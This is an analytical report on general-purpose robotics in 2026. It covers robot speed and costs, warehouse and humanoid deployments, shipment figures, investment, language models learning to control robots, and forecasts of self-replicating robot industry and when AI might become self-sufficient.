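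Even the fastest robots in Epoch's range, which are 3 times slower than a person, do only 0.8 of a worker's daily output. A robot that also works weekends, for 140 hours a week against a person's 40, matches a worker's weekly output if it is 3.5 times slower, so only the fastest robots in the range do at least as much as one worker.

A firm could also buy more robots. If a robot is four times slower than a worker but runs 20 hours a day, the firm would need 1.6 robots to match one worker, so low speed raises the cost of using robots but doesn't rule them out. This doesn't work everywhere. A conveyor that runs for one shift needs something that can keep up with it during that shift, and the robot's extra hours at night are useful only if parcels can wait. Running 20 hours a day also depends on reliability, because if the robot needs help five times an hour, the firm has to pay someone to be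 there overnight.

Rivière and Denain's argument that speed matters little is more convincing for homes. A robot that takes five hours to fold laundry, ten times as long as a person, can do it while the owner is at work. In factories and warehouses, speed seems to matter more than they allow. The robots in the table with regular paying work are also the fast ones, although this may only be because easier jobs can be done both faster and more reliably.

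### Warehouse robots at work

Vulcan is a fixed arm that moves items from storage shelves into compartments. It handles books, bottles and fragile things like a bag of sweets, and calls a person in the rare cases where it can't manage. Amazon keeps people out of the area where it works, and the arm can move only a short way horizontally or vertically.

Stretch, made by Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. It is on general sale for an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, and an employee has to bring it to each container. If Stretch works at human speed for 20 hours a day, it does the work of 2.5 people. Assuming a warehouse worker costs $50,000 a year, a $400,000 machine then pays for itself in just over three years, before maintenance. If containers arrive during only one shift, that takes eight years. The difference comes entirely from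 how much work the site has for the robot, since the control software is the same in both cases.

Amazon deployed its millionth robot in mid-2025, along with DeepFleet, an AI model that directs the robots' traffic and should make their travel 10 percent more efficient (Francis, 2025, *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot*). Rivière and Denain note that most of these robots have limited autonomy. In June 2026 Amazon unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*). By early December a new 62-billion-parameter model was running on 500 Amazon robots (HumanoidMegaHub), or about one in 2,000 of the fleet.

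Amazon has also withdrawn a robot called Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented it on the company's website in October 2025. According to an update dated 25 February 2026, Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in operations, though the underlying technology is still used elsewhere. Amazon withdrew it about four months after launch, which is a reason to give announcements less weight, even from the company with the most experience of running robots.

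Humanoids have made less progress in warehouses. In November 2026 GXO and the robot maker Apptronik, which have worked together since 2024, signed an agreement for GXO to rent Apptronik's Apollo robots, as reported in Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Starting in 2027, they will test Apollo in live warehouses on picking, packing, sorting and moving crates. Each use has to meet agreed targets for productivity and safety before deployment, which would begin in North America in late 2027 and reach up to 1,000 robots worldwide over four years.

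GXO also rents Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic crates) there under a paid contract. If a person can move 200 an hour, that is 500 hours of work, or about three months full-time.

The Japanese retailer Aeon opened a logistics hub in October 2026 with more than 90 robots that are three to four times as productive as human workers, according to HumanoidMegaHub. Aeon designed the site around automation, and robots have done best in sites designed that way. The hub cut 39 jobs in a year when Aeon's total workforce grew by more than 11,000.

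### Humanoid shipments and their buyers

The highest estimate of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 is over 50 percent above the lowest. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives a fourth estimate, from the research firm IDC, of nearly 25,000, up 432 percent in a year. Different definitions of a humanoid may account for some of the gap, since some companies in these lists sell two-armed robots that move on wheels.

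All the counts show rapid growth and Chinese dominance. Humanoid robot shipments rose again in the third quarter, to more than 16,000, and Counterpoint's total for the first nine months reached more than 38,000, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). In August, Counterpoint forecast more than 50,000 shipments for the full year, up from about 16,000 in 2025. Reaching that total would take about 12,000 shipments in the fourth quarter, fewer than in the third.

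The more interesting question is what buyers do with them. Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 is:

- more than 60 percent for entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data;
- about 19 percent for service and guidance, such as greeting visitors or handing over goods in unstaffed pharmacies;
- 13 percent for manufacturing;
- 5 percent for warehousing and logistics.

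The last two categories together come to about 4,000 robots. Activant Capital estimates that there are 450 million manufacturing workers worldwide, so this is fewer than one new humanoid for every 100,000 of them. The share of humanoids going to factories and warehouses has been rising, but was low to begin with. IDC (2026) estimated that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85 percent of humanoid deployments in 2025.

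Smart Analytics Global estimates that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent of shipments in the same six months, up from about half one year earlier (TechNode, 2026). Counterpoint's comparable figure is only about 37 percent, even if service robots count as commercial. The most likely explanation for the remaining gap is that Smart Analytics Global also counts robots that companies rent out for shows, which is a commercial use but has little to do with the robotics bottleneck.

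The third quarter's growth came mainly from service uses. Chimelong, which runs theme parks in China, may have nearly 1,000 robots from the market leader, AgiBot, by the end of 2026. UBTECH shipped about 3,200 robots in the quarter, up from about 1,000 in the whole first half, helped by a new series for interacting with visitors. Its share of shipments rose from 4.4 percent to 19.8 percent. Galbot's pharmacy robots went from a pilot to regular operation. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi told reporters that use in factories and warehouses was still mostly experimental, and the firm expects it to expand more noticeably in early 2027.

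*机器人也有“考核标准”了 智元发布首个“工时KPI”Worken* (温, 2026) reports that AgiBot's revenue was close to 2 billion yuan in the first half of the year. If all of it came from the 9,700 humanoids that Counterpoint counted, that is about 200,000 yuan each, or just under $30,000. Unitree's G1 sells for $13,500. Yee and colleagues thought that humanoids would have to cost $20,000 to $50,000 for large-scale adoption. Some are already that cheap, but most buyers still use them for shows, teaching and research. This supports step 3, the claim that control is the missing input, but only modestly, because the cheapest models are small and better software would not let them lift a heavy box.

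Some of this demand comes from buyers who use the robots to record demonstrations for training future policies. These sales are investments in better robot control and are weak evidence of what today's robots can do for customers.

### Orders, shipments and hours worked

A company can report a large number of robots at several points before any of them does useful work. Agility, which began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, reports more than $300 million in committed multi-year orders from customers including Amazon and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm (Alexander 2026, *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*). At the $30 an hour in Binder's payback calculation, $300 million would pay for 10 million hours of human work, or 5,000 people for a year. If customers expect at least that much work in return, they are counting on an enormous increase over the 500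 hours or so that Digit's crates at GXO represent. AGCO, a farm-machinery maker and one of Agility's newer customers, will not have Digit on its Kansas factory floor until 2027.

Production figures also don't show how many robots are in use. When AgiBot built its 10,000th humanoid in March 2026, it described "a significant portion" as active in real-world settings, without specifying how many. By October it had built 20,000 robots.

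That month AgiBot (2026) proposed a better measure, called Worken. 温 gives the formula:

effective hours = active robots × hours of autonomous work × output efficiency

Suppose that half of 20,000 robots are active, and that each active robot works on its own for six hours a day at 40 percent of a person's hourly output. Together they would do the equivalent of 10,000 × 6 × 0.4 = 24,000 hours of human work a day, as much as 3,000 people on eight-hour shifts. If the active share, the working hours and the relative output were each half as large, the same 20,000 robots would do the work of 375 people. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate that the number of robots produced is a poor measure of how much work they do.

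Worken also ignores the labour of the people who look after the robots. Ten robots that each need a full-time minder would score the same as ten that need none, although the first ten save no labour. A measure that subtracted the minders' hours would be closer to what a customer pays for and to what the growth models require.

### Did money follow capability?

Step 4 of the robotics argument is that better control would draw investment and deployment. These turn out to behave differently.

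According to Activant Capital, robotics start-ups raised $23.2 billion in 2025, about 4.5 percent of global venture funding, and another $21.6 billion by early in the second quarter of 2026, about 10 percent. The five most valuable Western start-ups in humanoids and robot models had a combined valuation above $73 billion. They had raised about $4.6 billion and deployed fewer than 400 robots, or almost $12 million raised per robot. Figure was valued at $39 billion after shipping about 150 robots, while FANUC, the largest maker of industrial robots, was worth about $36 billion, with annual revenue of $5.5 billion and more than a million machines installed.

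Activant Capital calculates that Figure would need about $2.6 billion in yearly revenue to justify its valuation by 2028 or 2029. If each robot rents for $1,000 a month, it would need about 215,000 working robots. Figure's factory now makes one an hour, or 8,760 a year if it never stops, so building that many would take nearly 25 years at the current pace. Production can speed up, but forecasts in this industry have been poor. Tesla aimed to build about 5,000 Optimus humanoids in 2025 and shipped around 150. The company reports that it has now begun production on a former car line in Fremont, California.

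Investors can reasonably argue that they are paying for capability that doesn't exist yet. In November 2025, Generalist AI reported that its robot models improved predictably with more data and computing power, as language models had. If that holds, spending on data will improve robots' control, and investment is meant to come before capability. Activant Capital accepts the argument but thinks today's prices already assume the optimistic case.

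Self-driving cars are the obvious precedent for investment in robots. General Motors' Cruise lost more than $10 billion, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion when Argo AI closed, but Waymo's cars eventually worked, more than a decade after the project began. Early investors correctly expected the technology to work, but misjudged how long it would take and which companies would succeed.

Customers have been more careful. They spend $10–15 billion a year on warehouse robots, according to Rivière and Denain, and about $40 billion on industrial robots overall. Almost all of this money goes to machines that do narrow jobs reliably. Where control has become good enough for a wider job, as in warehouse picking and commercial towel folding, customers have paid for robots to do it. This is the best evidence for the deployment half of step 4, although it covers only a few tasks, which also suit robots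 in other ways.

Rivière and Denain expect a big market for a $20,000 household robot that folds laundry and cleans with better than 90 percent reliability. A professional cleaner in the United States costs an average of $175 a visit, so someone who replaced a weekly cleaner with the robot would recover its price in a little over two years. Helix 2.5 was well short of 90 percent reliability on chores easier than these.

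There are also reasons to doubt that better control would lead factories to deploy many more robots. Rivière and Denain report the view that manufacturers have already given repetitive work to specialised machines and kept people for the work that requires thinking, which leaves few jobs for a dexterous robot. They respond that more general robots could reach small workshops. That seems partly right, and Activant Capital's count of 380,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs in the United States supports it.

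A related objection is that engineers often automate a job by changing it. Carbon Robotics sells a tractor-pulled machine that kills 100,000 weeds an hour with lasers and cuts the cost of weeding by 80 percent. The machine needs excellent vision but no hands. A humanoid that pulled weeds one at a time would have to solve a much harder control problem and would do the job worse. Some of the physical work in the growth models may therefore never need the general-purpose control that investors are paying for, though jobs like nursing and rewiring a house seem hard to redesign in this way.

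The latest investment has gone to companies across the supply chain. Between 30 November and 2 December 2026, Digua Robotics raised $400 million and the machine-vision company Cognex bought RealSense, which makes depth cameras, for $500 million, according to HumanoidMegaHub. OpenAI, meanwhile, merged its separate robotics team into its main research group in November because its general-purpose models were starting to control robots directly, Alexander reports, and it aims to first demonstrate its own humanoid in 2027.

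## Forecasts and arguments about when the constraint will lift

OpenAI's decision to merge its robotics team into its main research group makes sense if a good enough general-purpose model can also control a robot. Binder has made the fullest case that it could. He argues that an AI that did every remote job would have to be good at real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning as it goes, because jobs like mechanical engineering and animation require them. People use the same abilities to operate machines remotely, and machines under human control have long done skilled physical work. He concludes that such an AI could do physical work as soon as someone connected it to a suitable machine.

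Binder's conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a remote job. If operating a crane or a surgical robot from another building counts, the conclusion is true by definition. If only office work counts, it holds only if AI systems tend to gain skill with robots as they gain skill at office work. Binder doesn't think current systems are close to doing every remote job, so nobody can test his argument directly yet. But if the two skills tend to develop together, today's general-purpose models should be getting better at piloting robots.

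### Are general models learning to pilot robots?

In July 2026 language models were still poor at controlling robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) tested several of them on kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, using a simulated arm. Models that had to choose every movement themselves finished between 0 and 5.5 percent of the tasks. All of them did far better when they supervised a pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) model and could accept or change each movement it proposed, but they did worse than the VLA alone. The strongest models improved on the VLA only on three new tasks that it could not do at all.

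The models were even further from being able to keep a legged robot upright, because its motors need new commands about 83 times a second and the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce one. This matters less for Binder's argument than it seems to, because a small on-board controller balances a robot dog even when a person steers it with a handset. In the robot-dog experiments by Ilie and colleagues, volunteers with a handset learned to nudge a beach ball back to its starting point. Claude wrote a program that got the dog behind the ball, but the dog then knocked the ball about clumsily. The volunteers' own programs also failed, so the gap may be between steering and programming rather than between people and AI.

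Models differ more from people in how they learn from practice. People become fairly good at teleoperating an unfamiliar robot within hours. Berman and colleagues found that newer models improved from one attempt to the next, but deleting most of the earlier record from a model's input usually made little difference, so the models relied mainly on their last few steps. On a hard course that the models had to plan from a map, 20 practice runs did not lead to a single success.

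OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that it briefly led the RoboDojo ranking, ahead of π0.5, by specifying gripper positions directly. Astra was weaker at tasks that required precision. In tests described in 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), it put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

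Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded about twice as often. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF ran both models on a real two-armed robot, with 30 trials of each of 16 tasks, and average success rose from 19.6 to 41.2 percent. The new model spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier trials. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model had five practice runs per task on a simulated humanoid, then attempted ten new scenes with only the notes and code it had kept. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a toy piano. Across all the models, only five of 90 attempts at loading a dish into a dishwasher succeeded, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

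General-purpose models are therefore quickly learning to control robots, but it is less clear that this is a by-product of general ability. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that ranks robot policies, compares 21 language models and finds that those with higher scores on coding benchmarks usually control robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This supports Binder's view. But GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points above what its coding results predict, on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds of beating a rival. Playground believes that the leading laboratories have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though its data can't confirm this. In June, Ilie and colleagues had attributed Claude's progress to general scaling, with no concerted effort on robotics. If Playground is right, the newest general-purpose models are getting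 better at controlling robots partly because their developers decided to work on it.

Astra is still far too slow and expensive to be practical. 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that Astra takes 18.56 seconds to make one decision, while a BMW production line needs a part loaded every 37 seconds, which allows just under two decisions per part. Putting a pen in a holder took Astra four hours and cost $55. It may work better to have Astra choose among movements proposed by a VLA, which in one test raised the VLA's success rate from 5.83 to 25.83 percent.

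Researchers disagree about whether one large model will both reason and produce a robot's movements. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that this could well happen, while Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought Astra too slow to react and too large to run on a robot. Most of those at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference, expected general and specialised models to divide the work, according to 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026).

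### The leapfrog argument

On 17 August 2026, 17 days before Astra's release, robot progress still looked only loosely tied to progress in general AI. In *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, published that day by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, Michael writes that developers build robot policies on small language models, with 3 billion parameters for π0 and 7 billion for Figure's Helix. These models already recognise objects and follow instructions well enough, so a better language model doesn't make the robot move better. New releases from the leading AI companies had therefore made little difference to robots.

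Michael argues that this could change abruptly once general models pass some threshold of ability. They might control robots directly, or make the important decisions and use a VLA for the movements. They might also change how developers train robot policies by building simulations with realistic friction, working out a person's exact movements from ordinary video, or inventing better methods. Forecasts that extrapolate from the current pace of robot data collection would then be too slow.

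The direct route seems to have opened almost immediately. By Playground's measure, the best policy's odds of outscoring π0 rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. Dedicated robot models stayed on the slower trend. There is less evidence for the training route. One researcher gave Astra recordings of a real robot, and it built a matching simulation, but nobody has shown that policies trained in such simulations need much less real data. Michael accepts that they may need just as much, and that ordinary VLA training could reach human level first and make the leap irrelevant.

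If direct control keeps improving, it could spread unusually fast. Isola (2026) points out in *Robot-Use Agents* that a model in a data centre can use any robot with an internet connection, without the owner adding sensors or processors. Today's on-board policies need engineering work for each type of robot. Isola expects slow responses and lower reliability to hold direct control back for now. These problems matter most where a mistake could hurt someone.

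### Hands, touch and physical testing

A robot's body limits what even a perfect controller can do with it. Inference Magazine argues that thinking alone can't produce better bodies. Electric motors produce little turning force for their weight, react slowly and work badly at small sizes, which is a particular problem for fingers. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, is paying for several possible replacements. One is a layered material in which an electric current squeezes droplets of liquid to create a grip, and another uses synthetic muscle fibres. Other ARIA projects aim to give robots a sense of touch, for example with a skin whose conductivity changes with pressure.

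AI could speed up much of this work, for example by suggesting new materials or arranging the sensors on a fingertip so that the wiring fits. But someone still has to make the skin, put it on a hand and see whether it survives a month of hard use. Inference Magazine concludes that very good AI would reduce the rounds of building and testing but not eliminate them, and that the time needed to make prototypes would then limit how fast the work goes. How far this holds depends on how accurate physical simulation can become, since a simulator that predicted wear correctly would replace many of the tests.

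Touch also raises a data problem. Fortune (2025) quotes Brooks as writing that "today's humanoid robots will not learn how to be dexterous". Clara Collier, who moderated a debate on the subject for Asterisk magazine, summarises his argument that the sensors needed to record what skilled hands feel don't really exist, so there is no touch data to train on. She also gives the usual reply that self-driving cars make up for cameras that are worse than eyes by adding laser and radar sensors, and robots might similarly make up for poor touch.

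Binder also suggests avoiding the need for hands. People designed nearly every production process around human workers, but a robot doesn't have to grip a power tool if an engineer can bolt the tool to its arm. His goal is also less demanding than the one in Inference Magazine's essay, which asks what it would take to automate all human tasks. He wants to know what it would take for machines to produce more machines, which involves construction, machining and assembly, and he considers doctors and babysitters irrelevant to that. Both can be right. Expert operators finished every task on RoboDojo's real robots, which supports Binder for light work at a table, but those tasks show little about repairs done by feel inside a wall.

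### Robots that build robots

Solving robot control would not make physical work plentiful straight away, because somebody would still have to build the robots. A company that builds a new factory today also has to find workers for it, and it cannot manufacture them. If robots could do all physical work, they could staff the factories that make more robots, and increases in output could lead to further increases. Forethought calls this possible process an "industrial explosion".

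Forethought expects the first gains to come from people. AI could watch manual workers through cameras and advise them as they work, which Forethought estimates would make the average worker about twice as productive. It also estimates that better organisation would make firms three times as productive and that office workers moving to manual jobs would double the workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level, loosening the constraint without any robots. The estimate looks high, because the best firms are ahead partly because they have better workers and machines, so multiplying the factors counts some gains twice. Even a fourfold rise would be large compared with the ceilings in the weak-link growth models.

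The argument centers on the doubling time, which is how long a population of robots and factories takes to produce another of the same size. Forethought estimates it in two ways. The first uses US manufacturing, where about $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings adds $2.6 trillion of value a year (Forethought writes "billion", but the ratio is the same). At that rate, the equipment and buildings take about two years to produce their own value, and AI management might cut that to a year or less. The second estimate starts from a $100,000 robot that works day and night at twice the average worker's pace. It would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories that fast would be expensive, so Forethought raises the figure to one or two years, then lowers it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers.

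The five-month figure depends heavily on good control. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed, the fastest speed Epoch AI considered typical, does about $33,000 of work a year and takes three years to pay for itself.

Binder reaches a similar answer from more detailed data. He uses US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast the industries together could reproduce themselves if machines did all the work. He finds that physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would barely change the result, since they are a small part of the total. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

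Binder thinks growth would be slower at the start, with total production taking several years to double, because very few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools to make more are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid each other for machinery and builders. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

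Robots also get cheaper to build as more are made, so each doubling could be faster than the last. Forethought's sources suggest that the cost halves after production doubles between one and five times, and Forethought assumes that halving the cost halves the doubling time. The table applies this to a rise from 100,000 robots to a billion, which takes a little over 13 doublings.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Years to a billion robots if the first doubling takes one year | Years if it takes two |
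|---|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 13 | 27 |
| 5 | 8 | 17 |
| 3 (the average for the US economy) | 6 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |

The bottom row isn't realistic, because by the end the robots would be doubling every hour or two. Even with three doublings, the last ones would take about three weeks each, while a complex factory now often takes more than a year to build. Forethought acknowledges that some other kind of equipment with a slower learning curve could hold everything back. A range of 6 to 13 years therefore seems more reasonable than anything shorter, unless existing factories such as car plants switch to making robots on a large scale, as both Forethought and Binder expect.

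All of these calculations start from the day machines can do the work, so they don't help predict when that day will come.

### Bodies or brains

In the Asterisk debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI might become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems would have enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who covers robots and self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

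Cotra thinks humanoids are of little use today mostly because of their software, as she believes was true of self-driving cars. Lee puts more weight on hardware. He cites the human hand, but his more original argument is about wear. A person can work for decades, while a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week. On Binder's figures, a robot earns about $5,000 a week and pays for itself in six weeks. If it needed a repair costing more than $5,000 every week, it would never pay for itself, however good its software.

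Lee also cites Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. He visited the company six years before the debate and wrote that its robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but suspects a combination of repairs, human help and thin profits. The robots didn't need a technical breakthrough, so they are a good case against the idea that deployment follows quickly once control works.

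They disagree less about production. Lee accepts that growth in numbers becomes fairly predictable once a good humanoid exists, and he allows 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. If makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double that every year, they will have made 100 million by the end of 2036 and a billion early in 2040, which is within his range. The main dispute is whether today's humanoids are good enough for those 10 to 20 years to have started.

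Self-sufficiency is also a much harder test than transformative growth. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, with a person doing the rest. At 95 percent, the person's share matches Binder's one task in 20, which leaves room for a 20-fold rise in output if the person's time is fully used. Lee objects that the remaining work is scattered. A mine in Chile needs someone on site, even if there is only an hour's work a day. His view is therefore compatible with a great deal of growth, provided that firms can combine those hours.

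### Forecasts that have come due

Few dated forecasts about general-purpose robots have reached their deadlines, and of those that have, some were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of household challenges such as opening a door with a round knob. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he thought home robots were 15 years away. Briefly's *Why humanoid robots are learning everyday tasks faster than expected* reports that he expected the hardest challenges to take up to 18 months, but Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of the 15 within three months. They succeeded only about half the time on average, so although robots did the tasks sooner than Holson expected, his 15-year estimate for home robots may still prove reasonable.

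Rintamaki made the optimistic case at the start of 2026 in *The One Nine Thesis*, forecasting that by the end of the year robots could handle objects at human speed with at least 90 percent reliability across general real-world tasks. With less than a month left, robots are far from this. Helix 2.5 worked slowly and succeeded 56 percent of the time on three kinds of chore, and no system exceeded 13 percent in any category of RoboColosseum's open trials.

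Rintamaki's forecast holds for narrow work. π0.5 passed 90 percent on one RoboColosseum robot after training on each task at the same site, and Amazon's Vulcan picks items at about human speed. Robots have not combined human speed with generality.

Rintamaki's forecast is most useful for its reasoning. He argued that developers could scale up several kinds of training data more than 100-fold within the year, and cited the robot maker 1X, which had used 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of teleoperation. He was right about video, since NVIDIA alone published 100,000 hours in November. But robots did not become reliable on the forecast's schedule, which is a reason to doubt any forecast that treats more data as a stand-in for reliability.

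Other forecast dates have not yet passed. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, said in October that robots might tidy a room on command by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and that GPT-7 might solve robot control next year, according to 虎嗅网. The founders of the testing start-up Robocurve wrote on the site of the investor Y Combinator that the leading laboratories' target for general-purpose robotics is 2028.

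Playground's forecast is the most precise. On RoboDojo's real robots, the best language model now finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. Playground calculates that if progress continues for a year at the pace since September, the best model would finish nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 each. At the pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter.

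Reaching a 90% success rate would require the odds of success to rise 81-fold, and the fast trend has lasted less than three months. Two model releases eight days apart account for a fivefold gain, more than half of the rise on a logarithmic scale. A curve fitted to so few jumps can't show whether more will follow. The forecast drop in cost comes entirely from fewer failures, since each attempt already costs about $11.50. Even if the forecast is right, a worker paid $30 an hour who took the same three minutes would cost $1.50, about an eighth as much. Cheaper computing could close that gap, but that is a separate forecast.

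### How much weight the dates can bear

These cases are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they suggest a pattern. Holson was too pessimistic about when a robot would first do something. Rintamaki was too optimistic about dependable work at human speed, Lee about how fast working robots would spread, and Tesla about how many humanoids it would build. Forecasters who have just watched an impressive demonstration are probably most at risk of being too optimistic about dependability and deployment. Some forecasters also have commercial interests. Wang sells robots, and Playground and Robocurve sell evaluations of them. Brooks has published eight yearly reviews of the dated predictions he made in January 2018, so readers can check his record.

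A single forecast year for "general-purpose robots" combines at least three dates: when a controller works in unfamiliar places, when robots become durable and cheap enough to use there, and when factories have made enough of them. Recent evidence has brought forward estimates of the first date but is much less informative about the other two. Planning around one year is therefore unwise, but a plan that works only if robots remain clumsy until the 2040s now looks as risky as one that needs them in every home by 2028.

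Cotra and Lee suggest indicators to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to see measurements of how fast robot hands are improving, and a map of the chip and power industries that shows which jobs people still do. Lee thinks the best indicators are the number of humanoids, their cost and how easily owners can repair them. If robotics advances quickly but manufacturers build few humanoids, he would conclude that firms are pairing specialised machines with people, and that the people will be hard to replace.
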